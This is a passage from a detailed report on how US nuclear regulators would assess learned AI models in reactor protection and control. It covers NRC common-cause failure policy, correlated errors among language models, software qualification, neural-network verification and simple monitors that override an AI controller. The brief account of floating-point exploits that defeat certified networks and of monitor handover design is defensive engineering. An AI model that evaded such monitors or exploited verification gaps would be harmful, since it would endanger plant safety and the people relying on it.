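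Measurements of language models suggest that using different suppliers is not enough either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the two best models may therefore give less diversity than it appears to.

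Some of this agreement probably reflects the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. The reason matters little for safety if the errors coincide. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. All 37 gave the same wrong answer to one of these questions, and 36 gave the same wrong answer to each of six others.

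Conventional programs written by AI systems can also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. In one million test inputs, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

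Voting still helped on average. Groups of three failed 131 times per million inputs, compared with 387 for single programs, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the worst groups failed 419 times, so voting gave them little or no protection against a mistake that most of their members shared.

The same problem arises when one model checks another, as a designer might propose for the adviser in Case C or the dispatcher in Case D. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, partly because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

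These experiments involved exam questions and short programs, so their percentages do not carry over to a model that trips a reactor. An applicant claiming that two such models are diverse would have to measure how often they fail together on accidents that neither has seen in training. Real accidents are too rare for that, so most test cases would have to come from simulators. If the same simulator had produced the training data, the test could miss the errors that the two models share.

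## Showing that one software fault cannot disable protection

Nobody can reliably estimate how often a shared software defect will cause a failure, so a defense-in-depth and diversity (D3) assessment assumes that it does. The applicant must then show that the plant would stay within set limits. Until 2023, applicants generally had to provide a second, different means of protection for an important safety function. They may now argue instead that other design measures deal with the failure, or that it adds little risk.

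### The policy up to 1993

Regulators were concerned about simultaneous failures of redundant equipment before protection systems became digital. According to the NRC's Branch Technical Position 7-19, the agency's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, asked reactor manufacturers in early 1969 to examine their designs for failures that could affect redundant equipment at the same time. The introduction to the General Design Criteria, which followed in 1971, describes the criteria as incomplete and tells applicants to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection systems. Criterion 22 requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical" to prevent the loss of protection, but neither it nor the introduction specifies how much diversity is enough.

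Applications with digital protection equipment began to arrive in the 1970s. In April 1993 an NRC staff paper, SECY-93-087, proposed a policy for them. The Commission, the agency's governing board, replied that July in a staff requirements memorandum, which it uses to direct the staff. Under the resulting policy, if a shared failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a diverse means of performing either that function or a different one.

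The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"* (2022) describes how the Commission also relaxed parts of the proposal. Applicants could analyse shared failures with realistic assumptions, and the backup displays and controls did not have to be safety-grade. The staff had also wanted those controls hardwired (connected by dedicated wiring), but the Commission left that to be decided case by case.

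In December 1994 the NRC published NUREG/CR-6303, a method for the analysis. The analyst assumes common-mode failures inside the digital protection system and works out which parts need more protection. NRC reviewers divide a system into blocks, such as a computer or a piece of shared code, whose internal failures should not spread to other blocks. They assume that blocks using the same software can fail together, and may assume that diverse blocks work as designed. NUREG/CR-7007 (2010) sets out combinations of diversity for systems that need more of it. It also includes a method for scoring diversity, but the NRC warns against relying on the score alone because nobody has benchmarked the method.

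### What the Commission changed in 2023

The pressure for change came partly from industry. According to the NRC's *10th WGDIC Meeting*, an update on its digital work, NEI proposed a new approach based on risk assessment in September 2021, but NRC staff thought it might conflict with the 1993 policy. In the staff paper *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076), Dorman (2022) asked the Commission to allow risk-based arguments, on the grounds that digital design processes and risk assessment had both matured.

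The Commission agreed, with edits, on 25 May 2023 in SRM-SECY-22-0076. The policy still has four points:

| Point | 1993 policy | 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity with the new system installed | The same, with a depth of analysis that matches the system's risk significance |
| 2 | Analyse each assumed shared failure against every event in the safety analysis, using realistic assumptions | Use realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach, or both |
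| 3 | Provide a diverse means if the failure could disable a safety function | Show that the plant can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that it is not risk significant; provide a diverse means if neither argument succeeds |
| 4 | Provide independent and diverse displays and controls in the main control room, so that operators can start critical safety functions by hand | The same, but an applicant may propose a different approach if the plant design is comparably safe |

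The change to point 3 matters most for software. An applicant with a high-class system can now try to justify having no automatic backup. But the Commission tightened the staff's draft of this point, which said the assessment "may" demonstrate that the failure is acceptable. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* replaces "may" with "must".

NEI wanted to use risk arguments for point 4 too. Dorman considered that impractical, because without independent displays and controls the operators could not take over when a shared failure disabled the digital system. The Commission nevertheless went further than its staff had asked and added the sentence that permits a different approach.

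Veil (2023) told the staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that the rest of the 1993 decision remains in force. Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19 turned the new policy into review guidance in May 2024.

### Beyond the design basis

A plant's design basis includes the failure of any single component, because such failures are likely during the plant's life. The NRC instead classifies shared software defects as beyond-design-basis events. Its glossary defines these as possible accident sequences that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely.

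This determines how pessimistic the analysis has to be. A design-basis analysis deliberately starts from unfavourable conditions. A realistic one, which the NRC calls a best-estimate analysis, uses the power level, temperatures, pressures and flows the plant would probably have when the event began. It also counts on equipment the shared failure would not affect. Each event is considered separately, so an analyst who assumes a loss of outside power does not also have to assume a broken pipe.

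The limits are looser too, and depend on the event:

- For an upset that the NRC expects during a plant's life, any release must stay within 10% of the dose guidelines, and the reactor coolant pressure boundary must stay intact.
- For a rarer accident, the release may reach the full guideline value, but the accident must not violate the integrity of the coolant boundary or the containment building.

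One weakness in this reasoning is that the NRC treats these failures as unlikely while holding that traditional design analysis cannot predict their likelihood. The classification is therefore a policy judgement, and it is easier to defend for a simple program with a long operating record than for a new learned model. The assessment partly compensates by assuming that the failure happens, so the applicant benefits from the realistic assumptions but not from any claim that the defect is rare.

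### Failing to act and acting without need

A shared defect can stop protection from working when it is needed. The analyst therefore assumes this loss of function during each accident or upset in the safety analysis, and during normal operation.

The same defect could also operate equipment when it isn't needed, which the NRC calls spurious actuation. The analyst treats this unwanted action as the start of the event and does not add a separate accident. The results must stay within the limits in the plant's safety analysis report or the licence application.

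Operators can usually detect unwanted actions because instruments on the equipment show that it has moved. However, Branch Technical Position 7-19 warns that if software starts only one of two sets of emergency cooling equipment but reports that both are running, operators may need longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started. An assessment that considers only a complete failure of the software to act could therefore miss the worst case.

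### Ways to answer the assumed failure

The NRC guidance gives several ways to address an assumed failure. Applicants can combine them and use different ones for different parts of a system.

| Approach | What the applicant has to show | Difficulty for a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity inside the system | Each diverse part can do the whole safety job, without shared resources or engineering tools that could defeat them all | Models may share training data, simulators or training software |
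| Complete testing | The system gives the right output for every combination and sequence of inputs, and on every logic path | The number of cases is too large |
| Another design measure | The measure addresses identified causes of failure, with a sound technical basis | It is hard to list every way the model could misjudge the plant |
| A diverse backup | An existing system, a new system or an operator can protect the plant, and is unlikely to fail for the same reason | The backup has to be fast enough in each event |
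| Tolerable consequences | The plant stays within the limits even though the failure happens | A missed trip may have severe consequences |
| Low risk | The failure adds little to the calculated frequency of core damage and large releases | The model's failure rate is unknown |

Complete testing would be impossible for a model that reads 20 sensors, each with 1,000 distinguishable values. The inputs have 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, even ignoring the order in which they arrive.

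The guidance gives a watchdog timer as an example of other design measures. The timer puts equipment in its safe state if the software stops responding, and it must not depend on the software it monitors. It could detect a frozen computer, but not a model that keeps running and wrongly classifies the reactor's condition as normal.

The risk-informed approach normally begins with a bounding calculation. The analyst compares the plant's risk if the shared failure is certain with its risk if the failure never happens. The failure is not risk significant if the difference is below 1 in a million per year for core damage and 1 in 10 million per year for a large early release. The applicant must also preserve safety margins and defence in depth. If the application meets these conditions, the NRC accepts standard design and checking processes as sufficient, so the plant needs no diverse backup under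 point 3.

A reactor trip would have difficulty passing this test. Suppose a reactor needs one trip every two years, and a missed trip damages the core unless a backup works. If we assume the model fails every time, passing would require a backup that fails no more than 2 times in a million.

If the backup failed once in 1,000 demands, the applicant would need to justify a shared-failure probability of no more than 2 in 1,000 for the model. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 1,500 representative simulator demands without a failure. Reviewers may accept a conservative probability below 1 if the applicant justifies it. But Dorman wrote that the staff could not approve figures for high-class systems if those figures relied on design techniques that make failure less likely, because there was too little experience to quantify the effect.

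### Working through Case A

For Case A, the learned model that decides when to shut a reactor down, a diverse backup is the most practical answer. When a pressurised water reactor loses its feedwater, for example, the steam generators begin to run dry and remove less heat, so the pressure of the reactor's cooling water rises.

The analyst first assumes that all four copies of the model fail to trip the reactor, then compares the time available with the time each backup needs. The times below are invented to show the method.

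| Seconds after feedwater stops | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 | The reactor needs a trip, but every copy of the model classifies the plant as healthy |
| 45 | A separate automatic trip, if the plant has one, cuts power to the rod drives |
| 60 | Without that trip, an independent alarm alerts the operators |
| 100 | The operators trip the reactor by hand |
| 120 | The pressure reaches the limit used in the analysis |

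If the rods take 3 seconds to fall and the pressure then stops rising, the automatic backup leaves 72 seconds to spare, while operators who respond to the alarm in 40 seconds leave 17. If the operators took 60 seconds to respond, they would be too late.

The next step is to look for an automatic backup the plant already has. Section 50.62 of the federal code, a binding rule from 1984, covers upsets where the reactor fails to shut down. It requires boiling water reactors to have a second means of inserting the rods, diverse from the normal trip system. Pressurised water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a diverse trip. Westinghouse reactors need diverse equipment that shuts down the turbine and starts emergency feedwater, but the rule does not require that equipment to drop the rods.

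The amount of new equipment Case A needs could therefore depend on who made the reactor. A plant with a diverse trip could rely on it if it responds to this event, works in the expected conditions and does not share the model's weaknesses. An applicant with a Westinghouse plant might argue that emergency feedwater keeps the pressure within limits, since point 3 allows a different function to provide the protection. That argument would not cover an accident that begins with control rods moving out of the core by mistake. The applicant has to repeat this assessment for every event in the safety analysis.

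The backup does not have to be safety-related if its quality is good enough. An applicant can use equipment that the plant runs continuously, such as its normal level controls, as the backup without holding it to extra quality standards. A system that is normally on standby needs specific evidence that it will work, because daily operation does not reveal its faults.

If the applicant relies on operators instead, the NRC expects a human factors evaluation to show that the action is feasible and reliable. Simulator trials like those at Turkey Point could supply evidence, but an average response time would not be enough, because a slow crew could still miss the deadline.

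The operators' information and controls must also keep working after the assumed failure, so the operators cannot rely on an alarm produced by the failed model. A manual trip button should connect downstream of any equipment the defect could disable, so that its signal does not pass through the same computer. The operators' judgement could also depend on shared software. If they waited for advice from the AI in Case C, and its developers had trained it on the same simulator as the trip model, both systems might be wrong about the same accident.

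Point 4 requires a check of the whole control room. For existing water-cooled reactors, the NRC's examples of critical safety functions are controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, isolating the containment and keeping it intact. Operators need trustworthy displays and manual controls for these functions, as well as procedures and training. Installing a second automatic trip is not enough to meet this point.

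Finally, the analyst considers what happens if the model trips a healthy reactor. The plant should be able to handle this, because its safety analysis already covers ordinary trips. But the D3 assessment covers only one facility. If several plants used the same model, a shared defect might trip them at nearly the same time and remove thousands of megawatts from the grid.

The easiest design to defend would keep the existing fixed limits and two-out-of-four vote as the diverse backup. This could satisfy the assessment, but the new system would then be acceptable largely because the old one was still in place. The applicant would have to explain what benefit of the model, such as an earlier trip in some accidents, justifies the extra analysis and the risk of needless shutdowns.

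### Two recent reviews

In August 2021 the NRC approved a digital upgrade of the core protection calculators at Waterford 3 in Louisiana. These computers estimate how close the fuel is to its limits and can trip the reactor. According to the NRC's update, the plant used an alternate review process introduced in 2018, which requires fewer documents and lets the NRC approve a design before factory acceptance testing. The process is for designs based on NRC-approved topical reports, which are technical reports on a product or method. The supplier of a learned model would need to get such a report approved before a plant could use this process for the model.

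Constellation, which owns the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, asked to replace several analogue safety systems on two boiling water reactors with a single digital protection system. The NRC (2026) described this as the first such replacement it had authorised at an operating plant. Putting several functions on one platform means that one defect could disable more of them.

*I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) describes the design's separate backup, a Diverse Protection System that runs on Ovation, the platform for the plant's non-safety control system. The project also moves the functions required by section 50.62 to Ovation and adds automated aids that carry out some safety system operations for the operators.

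This arrangement protects against a defect in the main protection system, but Ovation performs several functions, so a defect in it might upset the plant and disable the backup at the same time. The main protection system would still be available and the plant might still be protected, but this makes the independence of the two platforms very important.

The NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) contains the licence amendments issued on 2 January. They allow Constellation to install the single protection system, use the automated operator aids, reclassify the equipment for failed shutdowns as non-safety-related, and remove several routine tests and an automatic function that reduced feedwater flow. As a condition, Constellation must finish testing critical hardware against earthquakes, environmental conditions and electromagnetic interference before it restarts Unit 1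 after the installation outage.

World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* reported that the new system would be installed in phases after approval, with the digital control rooms going in during refuelling outages. The NRC corrected the amendments on 12 February 2026, and Constellation was preparing another related licence request in July, according to Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications* (2026).

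Limerick's design includes a diverse system, so it provides little evidence about the new freedom to omit one, but it shows that the NRC will accept a backup on a non-safety platform.

### The dispute over relaxing diversity

The Limerick review gives some support to the industry's complaint about delay. Constellation applied in September 2022 and received approval more than three years and three months later, after sending 30 supplementary letters. Constellation (2026) put the project's cost at $167 million. A plant owner considering a similar upgrade could reasonably see the review as a financial risk.

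Not all of this was due to diversity, however. The cost covers the whole modernisation, and the letters cited in the licence condition concern hardware testing. Another letter replaced the entire application because Constellation had accidentally put proprietary information in the public version. These records do not show how much time or money the D3 assessment alone added.

NEI objected more specifically to assuming that the shared failure is certain. Risk assessments often use pessimistic assumptions about fires, and NEI argued in its comments on the draft guidance that adding this assumption to them could exaggerate the danger. It wanted applicants to be allowed to use justified best estimates. The NRC declined for lack of data, but left open the possibility of considering such estimates if experience provided better data.

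NEI also won a change in how applicants justify design measures that replace diversity. The draft guidance called for independent confirmation that the hazard analysis was correct and complete, which NEI considered a higher standard than the NRC applies to design-basis accidents. The final version drops independent confirmation and calls for the applicant to demonstrate that the analysis is "sufficiently correct and complete". Engineers may be able to show this for conventional software by tracing each known hazard to a design feature. Deciding what is sufficient for a learned model depends much more on the reviewer's judgement, because the most important hazard may be a situation that nobody thought to include.

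The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the staff's proposal reasonable and described a sound overall design with several independent divisions as the main protection against shared failures. But it listed failures that software introduces, such as a processor that locks up silently or a program that runs out of time before completing all its safety functions. It therefore wanted plants to keep a way for operators to shut down the reactor and start emergency equipment manually, without relying on software.

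The final policy only partly ensures this. The committee had asked the Commission to make clear that the unchanged 1993 positions still applied. Veil's memo did so, but its example was the 1993 decision that diverse displays and manual controls need not be hardwired. A plant could therefore propose a manual backup that runs on different software, and would have to show that the two programs are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The Commission's new alternative under point 4 allows further departures, although NRC guidance still generally expects the replacement controls to be independent, diverse and usable by trained operators.

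After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which involved a digital flight-control change, NRC staff compared the aircraft's certification with their own process for licensing and inspecting digital systems. They found no significant gaps in the NRC's rules, but identified practices and staff skills that the agency should maintain or could improve. The NRC was assessing its own process and finished before the 2023 policy change, so the comparison gives little evidence of how reviewers will handle an application with no diverse backup.

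## Qualifying safety software, and what a learned model would have to show

In the D3 assessment, the applicant assumes that the protection software will fail and checks whether the plant could cope. Even with a diverse backup, the applicant must also show that the software is good enough to install, which engineers call qualification. Much of the evidence concerns how people specified, wrote and checked the program, so it is hard to produce for a model that learned its behaviour from data.

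### What the rules require

Section 50.55a(h) of the federal code requires anyone who has applied since 13 May 1999 for a construction permit, an operating licence or approval of a reactor design to meet the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, according to the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025). Older plants have the alternatives described earlier.

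IEEE 603 covers the whole safety system, including its sensors and power supplies. It requires that no single failure can disable protection, that redundant channels are independent, that a protective action runs to completion once it starts, and that staff can test the equipment. It includes little guidance on how to write software.

IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for computers. The NRC endorses it in Regulatory Guide 1.152, whose 2023 revision accepts the standard's 2016 edition with some exceptions. Companion guides 1.168 to 1.173 cover requirements, testing, independent checking and version control. Although these guides are not binding, the NRC's binding quality assurance rules, in Appendix B to Part 50, require someone other than the original designer to check a safety-related design.

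For example, a channel might be required to vote to trip within half a second when the pressure exceeds 2,385 pounds per square inch. The developer links that requirement to a part of the design, then to particular lines of code, and then to tests just above and below the limit. A reviewer can follow the links in both directions to find any requirement that was never implemented and any code that may do something the requirements don't call for.

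A separate team repeats much of the checking. It has its own managers and budget so that the project's deadlines don't influence it. The developer must also show that the program always responds in time, even under the heaviest load. Each channel must perform its function without waiting for data from another channel or from a non-safety computer. The developer records exactly which version it tested and controls every later change.

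These demands apply to safety systems, which among the nuclear cases means Case A, the learned model that decides when to shut a reactor down. Most of them do not apply to the controller in Case B or the adviser in Case C, as long as each stays properly separated from the protection system.

### Demands a neural network could meet

A neural network is a series of simple calculations. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total on. Training sets the weights, and the developer can then freeze them. Once the weights are frozen, the same inputs will give the same output every time on the same hardware and software.

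Timing is also manageable. A network with 20 sensor readings, two layers of 50 units and one output has 3,550 weights, so each decision takes 3,550 multiplications whatever the readings are. A processor that does 10 million multiplications a second would finish them in less than half a millisecond. The running time of ordinary programs with loops and interruptions can be harder to bound. A language model's running time is harder to predict because the length of its answer varies. The developer can cut it off at a deadline, but the answer may be unfinished.

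Version control works for a frozen model because its weights are stored in a file. But changing the model requires much more retesting than changing a conventional program. An engineer who corrects one line of a conventional program can often show which functions it affects. Retraining may alter every weight, and with them the model's response to situations unrelated to the correction, so the developer would have to repeat nearly all the testing. A model that keeps learning in service has no fixed version to qualify.

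The channels can be independent if each copy of the model reads only its own channel's sensors. This could be difficult, because the main attraction of a learned trip is that it might recognise an accident from the pattern of many readings, and some plants may not have four separate sensors for each one. Sharing readings among the four copies would bring back the links between channels that the rules try to limit.

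A network would need a simple latch on its output to meet the requirement to complete a protective action. Without one, the network might signal a trip, then withdraw the signal a tenth of a second later as the readings change. The latch would hold the first trip signal until the rods are in.

### Demands it cannot readily meet

The first serious difficulty is specifying what the learned model should do. The requirement for the pressure trip fits in a sentence and defines the correct output for every reading. If engineers could write an equally complete rule for everything the learned model should recognise, they could program the rule and wouldn't need the model. The training examples are only a partial specification, because they give the correct output only for the situations they contain.

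An applicant could instead specify results, such as requiring the model to trip the reactor before the fuel reaches a temperature limit in each of 40 listed accidents. A simulator can test this, but the requirement leaves open what the model should do in an unlisted accident and how it behaves in versions of the listed accidents that fall between those tested.

Traceability fails for a related reason. Thousands of weights contribute to every decision, so no particular weight implements the requirement about high pressure. The developer could still trace a requirement to the examples that represent it and the tests that check it. This would be useful evidence, but it omits the step conventional reviewers rely on, in which a person reads the code and sees why it meets the requirement.

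The software used to train a model also poses a problem. IEEE 7-4.3.2 allows developers to use a software tool without qualifying it if people can verify its output. A compiler, which turns written code into machine instructions, can meet this condition because engineers can compare its output with the source code. A training program outputs a list of weights, which engineers can't check this way because there is no source to compare them with.

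The usual measures of test coverage are also uninformative for a neural network. Testers of conventional software check that their tests have run every branch of the program, which exposes code that runs only in rare conditions. A network performs the same multiplications for every input, so a single test can run nearly all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it handles other inputs. Testing every combination of readings is impossible, since the 20-sensor model described earlier has 10⁶⁰ of them.

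Machine learning developers normally keep some data out of training and measure the model's errors on it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, researchers at Southwest Research Institute described this to the NRC as a standard approach but called for additional systematic methods. The held-back data usually come from the same simulator or plant records as the training data, so they have the same gaps.

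An independent team could reduce this weakness by building its own test cases on a different simulator. But even a team organised exactly as the guidance expects would still be judging the model from its outputs alone, so a learned model can meet the formal requirement for independent checking while only partly fulfilling its purpose.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes AI as a system that can "go beyond defined results and scenarios", but qualifying safety software depends on having defined those results and scenarios.

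### Proving properties of small networks

Formal verification can avoid the limits of testing. A verifier takes a statement about the network, such as "for any inputs in this range, the output is below this value", and either proves it for every input in the range or finds one that makes it false.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a verifier to 45 experimental networks that give collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 internal units. The verifier proved many of the properties it was given, found counterexamples to others, and ran out of time on a few. The paper also showed that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so in practice the time needed can grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

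A network of that size could plausibly do the job in Case A, so the method might be practical there. It is far from practical for the language models likely to be used in Case C, which can have billions of weights.

An engineer might prove that the network always trips the reactor when the pressure is above 2,385 pounds per square inch, or that raising the pressure never changes its decision from trip to no trip. Both proofs would be valuable, but the first property is just the old fixed limit, which a relay can enforce without any proof. The network adds value in accidents that the fixed limits catch late, and those are the hardest to describe precisely enough for a verifier, so proof gives less assurance there.

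The proof must also match the program that runs. Verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard used that difference to construct inputs that a network got wrong even though a verifier had certified it against such errors. A plant could use a verifier that models the rounding, but the calculation would be harder.

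### Giving a simple monitor the power to override

The other main remedy is to leave the learned model unproven and add a simpler monitor that switches control to a fallback when plant conditions approach a limit. Only the monitor and the fallback then need the full evidence.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) proposes pairing a complex controller with a simpler, well-understood one. Its example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller designed for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The 777 is a working precedent for this design, but both of its controllers were conventional software, so it provides no direct evidence about how a learned controller might go wrong.

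The monitor has to act while the fallback controller can still recover. Suppose that in Case B the water level in a steam generator is normally 50%, and the protection system trips the reactor at 20%. If the AI controller makes a mistake, the level falls by half a percentage point a second, and the conventional fallback controller needs 20 seconds to stop the fall. The level will drop another 10 points after the handover, so the monitor must hand over control at 30% or higher.

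Now suppose the AI can close the valve completely and make the level fall by 2 points a second. The conventional controller would need to take over at 60%, which is above the normal level, so the monitor would be useless unless the AI were also limited in how far or how fast it could move the valve. Designers therefore have to restrict the AI's commands as well as monitor their effects, which may remove some of the performance that justified using AI.

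In Case A the simplest monitor is the existing trip system. It can trip the reactor when the model fails to, but it can't reverse a needless trip once the rods have dropped. To prevent needless trips, the monitor would have to be able to block the model's trip commands, and a faulty monitor could then block a trip that the plant needed.

A monitor could also check for readings unlike anything in the training data. Researchers at Southwest Research Institute recommended this, along with detecting abnormal outputs and finding ways to stop errors from spreading. It is hard to decide what should happen after an alarm. If an alarm trips the reactor, false alarms must be extremely rare. A detector that checks the readings once a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks would cause about 32 needless trips a year at one plant, compared with about 42 unexpected trips across the whole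 United States. Voting might not help much, since all four channels would receive the same unusual readings. Handing control back to the fixed limits would avoid the trips, but the model would then contribute nothing in situations unlike those in its training data.

Engineers could use machine learning more conservatively by studying a trained model offline, working out which combinations of readings gave it early warning, and writing them down as a fixed rule. The rule would then go through the ordinary process, with a requirement, code and tests that people can follow. It would probably perform less well than the full model, but the NRC already knows how to review it.

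### Where the NRC's guidance falls short for AI

In October 2024 the NRC issued a report by Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit, on gaps in the agency's rules for AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the researchers began with regulatory guides because these are often more detailed than the regulations. For each guide, they asked whether AI could be used within its scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that, and whether it gave enough help in evaluating the result. They then checked the regulations for conflicts with AI in the areas where they had found problems.

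They identified 71 guides with potential gaps and sorted them into eight categories:

| Category | The possible gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that people do tasks that AI might do |
| Special computations | Guides generally say too little about how to evaluate calculations made with AI |
| Preoperational and initial testing | AI may need extra tests, including tests of malfunctions and fail-safe design |
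| Habitability under autonomous operation | Guides on control-room air and radiation protect people, and might need to focus on equipment if no one is there |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do the routine checks; this category has the most guides |
| Software for safety-related applications | Existing guides are adequate for AI, but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals, as the underlying NRC requirements do |
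| Training and human factors | It is unclear how training should change, or when AI should hand control to an operator |

The finding on safety-related software means that the existing guides are broad enough to cover AI. The researchers still thought that guides and development standards might need to recognise AI's special features. They singled out the sufficiency and quality of the data, systematic testing, and how much documentation a developer should produce. An applicant for Case A could therefore use the current guides but would find little in them about how much evidence is enough.

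The researchers found few outright prohibitions. Most regulations require an action but don't specify that a human must perform it. The main conflicts are with rules that explicitly or implicitly assign the action to a person. Rules on calculation methods are also mostly flexible, except those for modeling emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (how well steel resists cracking), which call for physics-based methods.

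The researchers suggested writing new guides on the issues that cut across existing ones, instead of adding a passage on AI to dozens of guides. The NRC had an AI Regulatory Gaps Working Group by September 2025, when the group appeared on the programme of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The same programme included an exercise with two national laboratories on the safety analysis of a learned system that monitors the condition of equipment. Such a system is a much easier starting point than one that trips a reactor, because it only observes.

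The NRC has publicly reported only modest progress since then. Its *Super Intelligence* page, which uses that term for AI following an executive order of September 2026, lists accomplishments as of 4 November 2026. These include a steering committee and a September workshop on regulatory and technical considerations, but no new guide on AI in safety systems. Until there is one, each applicant has to propose its own standard of evidence and persuade the reviewers to accept it.

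### Experiments with AI on reactors

PUR-1, a small teaching and research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, has had fully digital instrumentation and control since 2019, which makes it a convenient source of data for AI research. In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Solution of Point Kinetics Equations for a Nuclear Reactor Digital Twin* (2022), Prantikos, Tsoukalas and Heifetz used measured settings from a PUR-1 start-up to train a neural network to follow the equations that describe how a reactor's power changes over time.

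The network's results agreed closely with a conventional numerical solution of the same equations, but its predictions became less accurate the further they went beyond the period covered by its training. The network had no control over the reactor. Comparing it with another calculation tested whether it could solve the equations, not whether the equations matched every detail of the real machine.

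In 2023, the same three researchers and Chatzidakis published a follow-up on training time. They simulated a range of power changes using PUR-1's parameters and found that a network trained on one could learn another up to 100 times faster. As in the earlier work, the network only made predictions, with an average error below 1%.

PUR-1 produces about 10 kilowatts of heat, compared with roughly 3 million for a large power reactor. At such low power the fuel barely warms up, so the reactor does not have the heating and cooling problems that dominate accidents at a power plant. Successfully predicting its behaviour is therefore weak evidence for Case A, although it may help engineers develop monitoring tools.

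In *Algorithm for Autonomous Power-Increase Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning and a Rule-Based System*, Lee, Arigi and Kim (2020) had software raise a simulated plant from 2% to 100% power. They used a learned controller where clear rules were hard to write and ordinary if-then logic for everything else. The system kept the plant within its limits and followed the established operating pattern. This combination is easier to qualify than a single large model because engineers can fully specify the rule-based part.

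Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025) compared a learned controller with a conventional one in *Nuclear Microreactor Transient and Load-Following Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Both controllers turned the drums that regulate power in a simulated microreactor, a very small nuclear reactor. The learned controller tracked the target better during short changes in power and performed better with noisy measurements. Over 300-minute runs, the conventional controller was more accurate, but the learned one stayed within 1% of the target even though it was trained only on short runs.

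These two studies concern normal operation, so they bear on Case B and not on a reactor trip. They give reasonable grounds to think a learned controller can perform well in conditions like those it was trained in. They can't show how it would handle rare conditions or errors in the simulator, which matter more for qualification.

### The 2018 edition of IEEE 603

The NRC proposed in December 2025 to write the 2018 edition of IEEE 603 into its regulations. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave 26 October 2026 as the publication date for the final rule. By 1 September the date had moved to 30 October, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, which takes its dates from the NRC. It is unconfirmed whether the NRC published the rule on schedule.

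The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) finds "no substantive difference" between the 1991 and 2018 editions, so the update would change little despite the 27 years between them. New applicants would use the 2018 edition, while an operating plant could keep its existing standard or choose either edition. The analysis estimates the total cost at about $163,000, of which the industry would pay $9,000.

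The most relevant addition is Clause 5.16, on common-cause failure. Only its first sentence would be binding, and it requires the design and development of a safety system to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat the safety function. The NRC treats the rest of the clause as guidance, partly because it leaves out the risk-informed options that the Commission approved in 2023. The duty to address these failures would therefore appear directly in a binding standard, but the word "address" still leaves the choice of method open.

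A related amendment would let plants that reclassify equipment by risk under section 50.69 use alternatives to the 2018 edition's clauses on quality and equipment qualification for safety-related equipment of low significance. They can already do this with the older edition. The amendment would not help Case A, because a reactor trip is highly significant.

A separate proposal could have more effect on who judges the evidence. In November 2026 the NRC asked for comments on changes to Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22 and its 2018 supplement, the guidance on digital changes that licensees make under section 50.59. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the draft removes language that seemed to stop licensees from using the guidance to modify or replace reactor protection systems.

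Such a change would still have to pass all eight tests, and Case A would still need prior approval. But if the trip limits stayed the same, a licensee might be able to install a learned component inside a new protection system without asking the NRC first. The licensee would then judge for itself whether the component was qualified.

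## Protecting nuclear plant computers from intrusion

Qualification shows that software does what its developers intended. An intruder could still alter the program after the plant installs it, or feed it false readings. Section 73.54 of the federal code requires nuclear plants to defend their computers against such attacks. The rule covers much more than safety-related equipment, so it can apply to an AI system that is exempt from most of the requirements for safety software.

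The rule grew out of a security review after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the NRC's *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021), the agency ordered plants to address certain cyber threats in February 2002 and added to the list in April 2003. It proposed a permanent rule in 2006 and issued it in March 2009.

### Choosing what to protect

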